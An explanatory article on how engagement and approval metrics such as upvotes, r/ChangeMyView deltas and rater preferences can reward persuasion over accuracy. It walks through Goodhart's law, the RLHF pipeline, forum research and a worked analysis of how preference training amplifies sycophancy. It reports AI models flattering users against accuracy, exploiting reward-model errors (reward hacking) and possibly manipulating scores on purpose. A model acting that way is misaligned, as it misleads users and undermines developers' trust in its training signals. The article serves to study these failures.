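# Engagement and approval metrics as training signals: when upvotes, likes and change-of-mind awards reward persuasion over accuracy

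## Background: goals, proxy measures and training signals

Engagement and approval metrics are scores that websites and AI developers compute from people's reactions to content, such as upvotes, likes, clicks and time spent reading. These scores help determine which posts readers see and how AI systems write, but they can reward persuasion over accuracy. On r/ChangeMyView, a section of the discussion site Reddit, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a point called a delta to a comment that changes their view. Suppose someone posts that cities should stop building bicycle lanes because the lanes slow traffic. One commenter replies that the evidence is mixed and that the effect depends on the street. Another makes up a study of forty cities, claiming it found that journey times fell by a third. This convinces the poster, who awards the second commenter a delta.

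Presumably nobody running the forum wanted that. Their goal, roughly, is for people to end up with better-founded views, but they have no way to count those, so they count deltas. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. An approval metric is a proxy built from favourable reactions, such as upvotes or the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer. An engagement metric instead records use or interaction, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits, so an angry reply counts the same as a grateful one. The rater is whoever supplies the reaction, whether a user, a paid annotator, a crowd or another AI model.

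The harm a bad score does depends on how people use it. If the moderators only add up deltas at the end of the year to see how the forum is doing, the invented study makes their report slightly wrong and does no other harm. If they sort comments by score, the invented study gets more readers than the honest reply, but there is still only one such comment. If a developer trains a chatbot to write more like the winning comments, the invented study becomes an example for it to imitate. In that last use, the score is a training signal, meaning feedback that leads a learning system to produce some outputs more often. Selection and training are harder to separate when the authors are human, because commenters can see which replies win and adjust.

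### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by measures of the money supply, as a manageable stand-in for inflation, and each tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018) that the breakdowns looked most extreme for the measures that the banks had picked as targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He writes that this remark, which people now cite as a law, was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

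The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was exam results. The more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less anyone can learn from that degree about a particular student.

The management scholar Steven Kerr had made a related point in 1975 in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward professors almost entirely for research. The professors respond sensibly to the reward, so the fault lies with whoever set it. This problem can arise without a statistical relationship breaking down, and a forum that hopes for truth but rewards changing people's minds has it from the start.

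A measure can fail in several ways, which call for different fixes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. The score equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest score also selects for lucky noise. For example, the most upvoted comment of the year is probably a good comment that was also posted early in a busy thread. This happens with every inexact measure. The top-scored comment is usually still the best choice, but it is less good than its score suggests. The size of the gap depends on how the noise is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyzed this model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* and found only a weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. When huge errors are more common than huge differences in real merit, the effect can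 be strong enough that, among the very top items, higher scores go with lower true value. This may well apply to a site where a few posts go viral for reasons unrelated to merit.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a proxy to extreme values, where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Votes may track usefulness well among comments with five or fifty votes, while a comment with fifty thousand may be a joke that reached people who never read the thread. This would be hard to predict from data on ordinary comments. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

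Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. If a forum gives every new comment ten free upvotes, vote counts will rise but the comments won't improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example that matters for chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, an automatic scorer may learn to reward length, and choosing answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no more informative.

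Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, such as a seller who knows that a site features its top-voted review and buys votes for his own review. Sometimes the reward itself creates the motive to game the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A forum that paid cash for deltas should expect users to open second accounts and use them to award themselves deltas.

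The four often occur together, and the invented bicycle study could be an example of more than one. A commenter who fabricates it because fabrications win is gaming the score. A chatbot that learns to sound certain because winning comments did may not be. Certainty accompanied knowledge in its training examples, and training copied the certainty. Gao and colleagues did not expect deliberate manipulation from the models they tested, which were too weak for it. They warned that their results might not carry over to models capable of it, and this warning matters more for the models of 2026.

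### How a chat model learns from ratings

Developers build a chat model in stages, and in the basic recipe human reactions enter at only one of them.

Developers start with a base model, a large neural network that they have trained to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then moves on to unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

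The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example questions with good answers and train it to imitate those answers piece by piece. The recipe behind OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT, which Lambert treats as the standard one, used around 10,000 examples for this step. The model then answers in the right format, but somebody has to write each good answer first, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written.

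The developers then collect judgements. Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the better one; InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which is usually the fine-tuned model altered to output a single number. They adjust it until the answers raters preferred get higher numbers than the others. The reward model can then score any text, including answers that no person has read.

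The final stage is reinforcement learning. The chat model writes answers to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though humans are mostly not involved in this last stage.

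Without a constraint, training would push the model towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those it started with. The weaker the penalty, the more the model can change to raise its score.

Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and it involves two proxies. The rater's choice stands in for quality, and the reward model's score stands in for the rater's choice. When an answer's score is far from matching its quality, the cause may be the raters' tastes or the reward model's poor estimate of those tastes. Adding more raters of the same kind would improve the estimate but would not correct for their tastes.

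Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that somebody chose as examples. Reinforcement learning trains it on scores for its own answers, so it can find ways of scoring well that appear in none of the examples. Some of these are real improvements, and others exploit errors in the score.

Leading developers in 2026 run many more stages than this. Much of the training for mathematics and code uses rewards that a program can verify, which don't depend on anyone's taste. Another family of methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs that raters compared. Preference training still shapes style, tone and other qualities that are hard to specify and have no answer key.

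The simplest way to optimise a score requires no training. In best-of-N, a developer has the model write N answers to the same prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The score has no effect when N is 1, but when N is 100 the user sees only the highest-scoring of 100 answers, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. A forum that shows its top-voted comments first does much the same thing with comments written by people. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers, a step called rejection sampling, the score also affects the model's parameters.

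Best-of-N is useful to researchers because they can change one number to vary the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the process pushes outputs towards high scores. In reinforcement learning, the pressure comes from longer training or a weaker drift penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality people want stalls or falls, occurs under both methods. This suggests that the imperfect score is the common cause, since best-of-N has no learning algorithm.

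### Sycophancy, persuasion and accuracy

The failure most often associated with training on approval is sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering a user's view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Researchers have not used the word consistently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces it from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who "do whatever it takes to make you short-term happy", to later work on language models that repeat back a user's preferred answer or favour the user's beliefs over the truth. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that one research team changed its label from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts in 2024.

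Counting how often a model agrees with users is a poor measure of sycophancy because users are often right. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a stricter test with three necessary conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a stated belief, a leading question or a claim to expertise. The model's response must shift towards that cue. The shift must also make the answer worse, for instance by dropping a correction, overstating confidence or leaving a shaky premise unexamined. If a user calls their business plan brilliant and the model praises it without examining the numbers, the model is being sycophantic. It is not being sycophantic when it comforts someone who is upset or changes its answer in response to new evidence.

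An answer can be sycophantic under this test without containing a false statement, so fact-checking alone will miss some cases. Somebody also has to judge what a sound answer would have looked like, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for advice about a marriage. Li and colleagues have so far tried the scheme only in a pilot of 48 items.

Persuasion and sycophancy work in opposite directions, though they are easily confused. Persuasion moves a person's stated belief in a chosen direction, whether or not that is toward the truth, while a sycophantic model shifts its own position to match the user's. The model can win a lot of approval without persuading anyone, just as a comment can collect upvotes from readers who already agreed with it. A comment can also change someone's mind but annoy them, which increases persuasion but not approval. Accuracy is separate from both because it depends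 on whether the claims are true, which can't be determined from people's reactions. Even a true conclusion doesn't show that the argument for it was sound. For example, bicycle lanes might really speed up traffic in the poster's city, in which case an invented study has led someone to a correct belief.

All three can also rise together. If a third commenter had written an accurate reply that linked a real study, explained which streets it covered and answered the poster's doubts, it might have changed the poster's mind and earned upvotes. Training often begins this way too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit their scores, reports that a high proxy reward goes along with genuine quality early in training, but that the proxy breaks down later, once optimisation reaches outputs unlike those the scorer learned from.

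## What an upvote or a change-of-mind award measures

An upvote adds one to a comment's total, whatever the reader's reason for clicking. A reader who upvotes a comment about bicycle lanes may have noticed that it is correct. She may also have agreed with it before she opened the thread, liked its tone, or taken its length as a sign of effort. She probably saw the running total next to the button too. Whether she saw the comment at all depended on when the commenter posted it and how high the site placed it, which often depends on earlier votes.

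The vote is still some evidence of accuracy, but a comment's correctness can affect it only through what the reader can detect. If she can't tell an invented study of forty cities from a real one, two comments that cite them will seem equally accurate to her, and her vote will depend on their other qualities.

A delta, the change-of-mind award on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, looks like a more careful measurement than an upvote. The person awarding it must have held a view, read an argument against it and explained what changed. Researchers have years of public deltas to study, and AI developers have since used the forum to score how persuasive their models are.

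### How r/ChangeMyView works

Kal Turnbull founded the forum in 2013. He was 18 at the time, according to Boing Boing's *Change My View* (2018). By early 2019 the forum had more than 688,000 members.

An opening post must explain the reasoning behind the opinion in at least 500 characters. The poster must be open to changing his mind and, as South Carolina Public Radio (2017) reported, willing to reply within three hours. Direct replies must challenge some aspect of his view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. The moderators delete replies that only agree, along with insults, jokes, bare links and accusations of bad faith.

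To award a delta, a user replies to the comment with the delta symbol and an explanation of what changed. A program called DeltaBot checks that the explanation is long enough, confirms the award and updates a public leaderboard. The commenter's delta total also appears beside their username. The forum's instructions, quoted in The Next Web's *Reddit’s r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019), tell any user whose view has changed to award a delta, but most research counts only those from the original poster.

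The rules also ban sarcastic deltas, joke deltas and "super-upvote deltas", which people give because they like a comment a lot (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023, *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*). In one comment that broke the rule, a user awarded a delta because the other person at least understood how the user felt. So the moderators are trying to keep approval out of the measurement. They usually respond to a misused delta with a warning and seldom remove the comment.

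### What a delta certifies

A delta records that one person reported a change of view and gave a reason for it. The change can be small. The Next Web describes a thread in which the poster argued that hospitals should admit overweight people to make them lose weight, as they admit anorexic patients to make them gain it. A commenter replied that hospitals admit anorexic patients because of immediate dangers such as an irregular heartbeat, and would admit an obese patient in the same state. The poster awarded a delta and wrote that this addressed "a small part of what I've been thinking". That delta counts the same as one from someone who abandoned their whole position. A proposal on the discussion site LessWrong, *Suggestion implement a change my view feature*, included separate big and little deltas for this reason.

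r/ChangeMyView rewards persuasion in only one direction, away from the original post's view. Replies have to disagree with the post, and DeltaBot rejects any delta awarded to the person who started the thread. A poster who was right from the start and persuades twenty challengers therefore gets no delta.

Suppose 100 people post opinions, 60 of them correct, and commenters change 30% of minds regardless of who is right. Then 18 of the 30 people who change their minds were already right. For most deltas to mark an improvement, posters who are wrong would have to be more than 1.5 times as likely to change their minds as posters who are right. This example is too pessimistic about the real forum, since someone who is broadly right can still pick up a useful qualification. It's also reasonable to expect wrong posters to be easier to persuade, because better evidence exists against their views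 and dozens of commenters can look for it. But we can't tell from the number of deltas how much easier they are.

The rules of r/ChangeMyView don't require comments to be accurate either. Koshy and colleagues asked 798 users to pick the forum's five comment rules out of a list of ten. The five decoys came from other parts of Reddit. One required people to back up factual claims with a qualified source, and another required them to keep information quality high. Both could serve as decoys because r/ChangeMyView has no such rule. Its rules allow rude comments to be removed but set no penalty for false ones, so an award is valid even if the invented bicycle study convinced the poster.

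A reported change of mind may not be real, and it may not last. In 2015 a moderator, Peter Hurley, wrote to the economist Bryan Caplan to suggest the forum as a source of data on debating tactics. Caplan (2015) published the letter, and a reader asked in the comments about people who pretend to hold a view so that they can be publicly converted from it. Hurley replied that this happens, but not often, and that such people tend to give themselves away by conceding completely to the first replies. He thought soapboxing, where someone posts with no intention of reconsidering, was much more common. Moderators removed perhaps two or three of those posts a day. Another reader said that arguments had changed his mind on moderately important topics, but that his views had later changed back. A delta awarded minutes after reading a comment can't show whether the change will last.

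Hurley also mentioned that DeltaBot had been broken for a few weeks and that another moderator was tracking awards in the meantime. This matters a little for research, because any award the moderator missed would make a successful comment look like a failed one.

Some commenters want to earn deltas. Dayter and Messerli, in *Persuasive language and features of formality on the R/CHANGEMYVIEW subreddit*, summarise interviews by Jhaver and colleagues from 2017, in which earning deltas was one of the main reasons for taking part, alongside changing people's opinions and learning to be persuasive. Dayter and Messerli also found commenters asking posters for a delta. The award doesn't push users towards accuracy, but the community's norms do, because users are strongly attached to evidence. In a sample of 100 passages, users often treated "persuade" as a slightly dirty word, closer to manipulation,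 and described changing a view as showing with facts that it was wrong.

### What winning comments have in common

Dayter and Messerli collected about six million comments from the forum's first seven years and found that only 1.0% had won a delta. Winning comments averaged about 239 words, against 109 for the rest. They then compared winners with a sample of other comments of similar average length to see whether formal or informal writing did better. Nearly all the differences on measures such as sentence length, hedging, imperatives and complex vocabulary were too small to matter, so much of what looks like a persuasive style may just be length.

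*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), the study that most later work builds on, collected more than 18,000 discussions from January 2013 to May 2015 and held out another 2,263 from the following months for testing. In threads with at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Regulars might have been quicker to reply, so the researchers repeated the analysis with people commenting for the first time, and arriving early still helped. Being early probably doesn't make a comment more accurate, but it could make the comment newer to the poster, because early challengers can raise the obvious objections before anyone else does.

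Challengers who exchanged a few replies with the poster were also more likely to succeed, but long exchanges rarely worked. Challengers who had replied five times succeeded about once in 3,000 cases, and none of the 129 who replied six or more times did. Presumably posters either see the point fairly soon or refuse to change their minds.

To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each argument that won a delta with the losing argument in the same discussion whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with it. This gave them 3,456 pairs, plus 807 for testing. Both arguments in a pair addressed the same poster and mostly made similar claims, so differences in phrasing should stand out. Someone guessing at random would pick the winner half the time. Always choosing the longer opening reply raised accuracy to about 60%, and a model using the overlap in wording between each reply and the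 original post reached about 65%.

The winning replies used fewer of the poster's content words. This is mildly encouraging, since new words may mean the commenter brought new information or a new angle. Winners also included more links and used calmer language, and both patterns held when the researchers cut the longer reply to the length of the shorter one. They did not claim that any of these features caused the success.

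Other work supports the finding about links. According to Dayter and Messerli's summary, Priniski and Horne's *Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View* (2018) examined 100,000 comments from 500 threads, counted web links and statistical language as evidence, and found that comments with evidence were more likely to win. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* (Papakonstantinou and Horne, 2023) compared the forum's all-time top delta-earners with equally active but less successful users. The top persuaders were more likely to cite external evidence. They also wrote longer comments, went back and forth more, argued more from morality and used less informal language.

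Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, got a rather different result. They took 3,051 posts from Tan and colleagues' dataset, cut each discussion off at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how likely a delta was to follow. Another language model labelled the replies with ten kinds of strategy. They then used a regression to estimate how each strategy related to success, with a positive coefficient meaning that deltas were more likely.

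Conceding points or offering a compromise had the largest coefficient, at +0.86, followed by building empathy and rapport at +0.39. Directly challenging the poster's assumptions had a coefficient of −0.37, and changing the subject had one of −0.48. Logical reasoning and evidence had a coefficient of −0.16, so comments with more of them did slightly worse.

The last figure is one of the weakest, with a p-value of 0.029. A standard correction for testing ten strategies would require a p-value of about 0.005, which the results for concession, empathy, challenging and changing the subject all meet. The model also included interactions between each strategy and the first model's forecast, so a coefficient isn't a simple average effect. Those forecasts were poor, doing slightly worse than the study's simple reference forecast even after the researchers rescaled them. A reasonable reading is that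 concession and empathy are associated with more deltas, head-on refutation is not, and factual evidence has no clear association either way once the model accounts for the comment's tone.

Concession could also be partly a sign that a conversation is going well, and such conversations tend to end in deltas.

Agreement also affects the measurement through shared values. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a language model to rate comments on 19 values from a psychological theory, such as personal achievement or concern for society as a whole. Their main analysis covered 135 posts that each had both a successful and an unsuccessful exchange. Successful challengers tended to express values closer to the poster's at the outset, and the two sides moved closer as they talked. A cyclist who opposes bicycle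 lanes, for example, will probably take the case for them more seriously from someone who also cares about cyclists' safety. Two equally accurate comments therefore have different chances of earning a delta if the poster shares one commenter's values more than the other's.

Storytelling seems to make little difference to whether a comment wins a delta. In *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions*, Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic story detector over about a million comments from the same 2013–2015 dataset. It found a story in 5.06% of comments that won deltas and 4.63% of those that didn't. The difference is tiny, though statistically significant with that many comments. Within threads where someone won a delta, the winners used slightly less narrative than everyone else.

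The same study reports that "poor debaters" told more stories than good ones. This finding deserves some suspicion because the study defined a poor debater as anyone whose comments had never won a delta, which covered 68,040 of about 72,500 users. When only one comment in a hundred wins a delta, most people who comment once or twice will fall into that group however well they argue.

### Why the findings pull apart

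These studies conflict most visibly on evidence, which is associated with success in three of them and with slightly less success in the fourth. Some of the conflict comes from how they define evidence. Tan and colleagues counted links, while Priniski and Horne counted links and statistical language. Freeborn and colleagues had a language model decide whether a comment was "using logical reasoning and evidence", a category that includes analogies and appeals to logic. They put citing evidence and quoting sources into a separate category about establishing credibility, whose coefficient was +0.07 and not significant. A comment that links to a traffic study could therefore fall into either category or both, and the findings that links helped and evidence didn't may be about different comments.

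The two studies also make different comparisons. Tan and colleagues compared two similar replies to the same person, one of which changed that person's mind, while Papakonstantinou and Horne compared users' success over their whole careers. A habit can be more common among successful users without making any particular comment more persuasive. People who cite sources may succeed because they know more, choose threads they know about, or put more work into everything they write. Similarly, top persuaders have more back-and-forth with posters than their peers do, but a sixth reply to the same stubborn poster almost certainly won't change that poster's mind.

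Priniski and Horne found that people cite considerably more evidence on social and moral issues, and that people don't easily give up their beliefs on these issues. Evidence could therefore look useless or even harmful in an analysis that ignores topic, just as hospitals look dangerous if one ignores how ill their patients were.

These studies are also less independent than they look. Freeborn et al., Nabhani et al. and Vuyyuru et al. all used data that Tan et al. collected from threads now more than a decade old. Anything odd about the forum in those years would be in the data for all four studies.

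Even if the studies agreed perfectly about evidence, they wouldn't show that winning comments are more accurate. A link counter scores a careful review article and a bad blog post the same, and a language model can label a comment as citing evidence even if that evidence doesn't exist. The studies support a narrower claim, that *looking* well sourced is sometimes associated with winning. On a forum full of people who like checking sources, looking well sourced may be a decent proxy for being well sourced. It would be a worse one if commenters learned to produce convincing fakes.

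### Upvotes and the votes before them

Upvotes come from whoever happens to be reading, and many of those readers will already have an opinion, whereas a delta normally comes from the one person who has publicly committed to the opposite view.

Approval tends to reward comments that agree with the reader, while a delta rewards a comment that changes the reader's mind. In one sense the delta is harder to earn, because flattery alone shouldn't be enough. But it also gives commenters a reason to change the minds of people who are already right, an incentive that counting approval doesn't particularly create. Neither reaction involves checking whether the comment is true.

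Researchers have sometimes treated approval as a measure of persuasion. Wei and colleagues argued in 2016 that karma, Reddit's running count of upvotes, was a more promising measure of persuasiveness than deltas, the awards for changing someone's mind, mainly because deltas were so scarce. In their data, from popular threads, only 0.5% of comments had one. Dayter and Messerli reject this because an upvote shows only that somebody found something to like. They seem right, since the scarcity of deltas is a good reason to collect more data but doesn't make upvotes a measure of persuasion.

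In favour of votes, Wei and colleagues found that features related to argument predicted karma best, and that surface features such as word counts and punctuation were unimportant. But the most useful argument features measured how similar a comment was to the original post and to earlier comments, so the result doesn't show that voters recognise sound reasoning. The study also found that early comments did better, as Tan and colleagues found for deltas.

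Early comments have more time to collect votes, and each vote may also attract others. Observational data can't easily separate these effects from quality, because good comments get early votes too. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) solved this problem with an experiment on a news discussion site similar to Reddit. Over five months, the researchers took about 101,000 new comments and randomly gave some a single upvote, gave others a single downvote, and left the rest alone. Random assignment should have made the groups equally good on average.

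The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched one. The final scores of these comments were 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to vote the comment back up. The herding varied by topic and by whether the voter was a friend of the commenter.

A quarter is a large effect for one vote. It means a comment's total isn't a count of independent opinions, so collecting more votes won't average the error away as it would if each reader judged alone. Users also resisted unfair downvotes but went along with unfair upvotes, so the errors that remain are mostly overestimates.

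Still, a ranking distorted by herding can reflect what readers like. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity Dynamics and Intrinsic Quality in Reddit and Hacker News*, estimated how many votes each article would have received if the sites had shown them all equally and without bias. Actual popularity followed this estimate fairly closely. But Stoddard defined quality as the votes an article would get under those conditions, so his result can't show whether readers like what is true.

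### Votes against correctness

Finding that out requires an outside standard. For programming answers, experts and software tools can provide one by inspecting the code for faults, whatever its score. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers ask and answer questions, and readers vote on the answers. The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. Developers have since used votes from sites like this to train chatbots, so the quality of those votes matters.

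Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, labelled 785 answers containing code for security tasks as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had a higher average score, 14 against 5. They also had about twice as many views, but that apparently explains only part of the gap, since dividing average score by average views gives roughly 3.8 points per 10,000 views for insecure answers and 2.7 for secure ones. Reputation wasn't a reliable sign of security either, as 34% of the answers from highly reputable users were insecure.

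Insecure answers can collect more votes even if programmers don't prefer insecure code. Older answers have had longer to collect votes, and some of them probably recommended methods that were acceptable at the time. Insecure code is also often shorter and easier to get running. If a programmer gets an error about a security certificate, an answer that switches off the certificate check will make the error disappear immediately. He tries it and upvotes the answer because he saw it work.

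*Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2018) found a weaker version of the same problem in a broader study. It checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts for misuse of programming libraries, such as opening a file and never closing it. The researchers learned normal patterns of use from a large collection of public code and flagged departures from them. About 31% of the posts contained a potential violation that could lead to a crash or another fault. Some of the flagged code may have been harmless in context, and people often leave out safety checks to keep an example short. But accepted and highly voted answers weren't necessarily more reliable than the rest, so readers couldn't rely on the score to find robust code.

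Both studies examined faults that are easy to miss. Votes should be a much better guide to whether an answer runs at all, because the next person to try a broken one will find out within minutes and can vote it down or leave a complaint. Stack Overflow would hardly have become so useful to programmers otherwise.

People can also judge accuracy better when they are asked about it directly. Koshy and colleagues cite an experiment by Resnick and colleagues in which eight crowdworkers rated whether content was misleading, and their ratings were a reasonable approximation to a single journalist's. People who upvote a post may be making the same judgment, or they may just have found it funny.

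## How optimising a score amplifies the raters' biases

If a developer trains a chat model on thousands of votes from raters who slightly prefer agreement, the model can end up agreeing with users far more often than the raters' choices would suggest. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens and how large the effect should be.

### How training reweights answers

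Take one prompt, such as a message claiming that bicycle lanes slow traffic, and suppose the claim is false. The starting model, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned, could give many different answers. Write π₀(y) for the probability that it gives answer y, and r(y) for the reward model's score for that answer. RLHF looks for new probabilities π that make this quantity as large as possible:

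average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero if nothing has changed. The second term penalises drift from the starting model. A larger β weakens this penalty, which increases the optimisation pressure. Some papers use β the other way round. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), for example, multiplies the penalty by β, so a larger β there means less pressure.

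The best possible π has a simple form:

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a weight that grows with its score, then divided by Z. Z is the average weight over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised version, training makes some existing answers more common and others rarer, but adds no new ones.

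Now let g(y) be any feature of an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. Training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to have larger weights, and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. So training increases any feature that goes along with high weights, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

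When optimisation pressure is light (small β), the weight exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is roughly β × Cov(g, r). Its direction then depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

### A 60–40 preference under pressure

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the false claim and 70% correct it. Raters shown one of each choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose the first. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the difference is ln 1.5, about 0.405. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers have the same score and all corrections score 0.405 lower.

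If the corrections score 0, then at β = 1 each correction has a weight of 1 and each agreeing answer has a weight of 1.5. Z is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.15, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 0.45 / 1.15, or about 39%. The covariance formula gives the same rise of about nine percentage points, since the covariance is 0.45 − 0.3 × 1.15 = 0.105, and 0.105 / 1.15 is about 0.09.

Stronger pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 again for each unit of β:

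| Pressure | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Agreeing share |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1 | 30% |
| β = 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| β = 2 | 2.25 | 49% |
| β = 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| β = 10 | 57.7 | 96% |

These raters would choose the correction 40% of the time, but at β = 10 users get it 4% of the time. The raters' preference is the same in every row of the table.

A β of 10 is a plausible setting. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used a penalty weight of 0.1 in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which corresponds to β = 10 here. But in practice, training usually stops well before the theoretical optimum, so 96% is an upper limit for this example.

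Shapira and colleagues note that the effect shrinks when the starting model is already confident, because it then has few agreeing answers to amplify. This protects well under light pressure but much less under high pressure. If only 1% of the starting answers agree, the share rises to 1.5% at β = 1 and to 37% at β = 10.

### Best-of-N uses only the ranking

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, has a similar formula. The change in the average of g is

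N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U(y) is the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. With N = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile has a U³ of 0.73, and a median answer has 0.125.

If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the procedure returns a correction only when all N candidates are corrections. With N = 4, the chance of that is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so 76% of the selected answers agree with the user, which matches the result for β = 5.

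Best-of-N depends only on which candidate scores highest, so a lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 10. Exponential reweighting also depends on the size of the lead. If the gap between agreement and correction were 0.01 instead of 0.405, reweighting would need a β of about 200 to reach 76%, while best-of-4 would still reach it.

In practice the two groups' scores overlap. If an agreeing answer outscored a correcting one in only 60% of pairs containing one of each, best-of-2 would select an agreeing answer 34% of the time, compared with 51% if agreeing answers always scored higher.

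### Why a majority for agreement isn't enough

Shapira and colleagues also asked which voting patterns lead to a reward that favours agreement. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one bear directly on this, and they call these mixed pairs. For each mixed pair, let q be the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing answer. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds across the pairs:

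B = average of ln(q / (1 − q))

In the worked example, q is always 0.6, so B is 0.405. If a single score per answer can reproduce the raters' preferences, B equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. Light optimisation pressure increases agreement if B is positive and reduces it if B is negative.

Counting votes can give a different result from averaging log-odds, which gives lopsided pairs much more weight. Suppose 90% of the corrections are dull and lose to agreement 60 to 40. The other 10% are so clear and well supported that raters choose them over agreement 99 times in 100. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, but B is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.095. Training therefore reduces agreement, because it makes the excellent corrections much more common. At β = 1, the agreeing share falls from 30% to 4%.

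Shapira and colleagues prove that the average reward can favour correction even when a majority of any size short of unanimity favours agreement. Their construction includes a few agreeing answers that lose very badly. In this case, optimisation reduces agreement only when the optimisation pressure is light, because the result under strong pressure depends on the best answers and very little on the worst.

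For the same reason, B doesn't fully predict the effect of strong optimisation pressure either. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, and at β = 1 their share rises from 30% to 49%. At β = 5 their share is only 0.2%, because the corrections that score 3 now make up almost all the answers.

Rare answers with high scores can just as easily be bad. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, where the least acceptable one has the highest reward but a starting probability of only 2%. The reward looks informative on ordinary samples, where the good answer outscores the mediocre one, but strong optimisation moves probability onto the bad answer.

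Real preferences may also not fit one score per answer, for instance if people choose X over Y and Y over Z but Z over X. To guarantee a reward gap in favour of agreement, B then has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors. Suppose all the choice probabilities, real and predicted, lie between 20% and 80%. By Shapira and colleagues' bound, a B of 0.405 guarantees this gap if the predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than about six percentage points on average.

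B measures a bias towards agreeing with the user, not towards one side of an issue. Raters might favour agreement both when the user attacks bicycle lanes and when the user defends them. Balancing the two sides in the training data will therefore not remove this bias.

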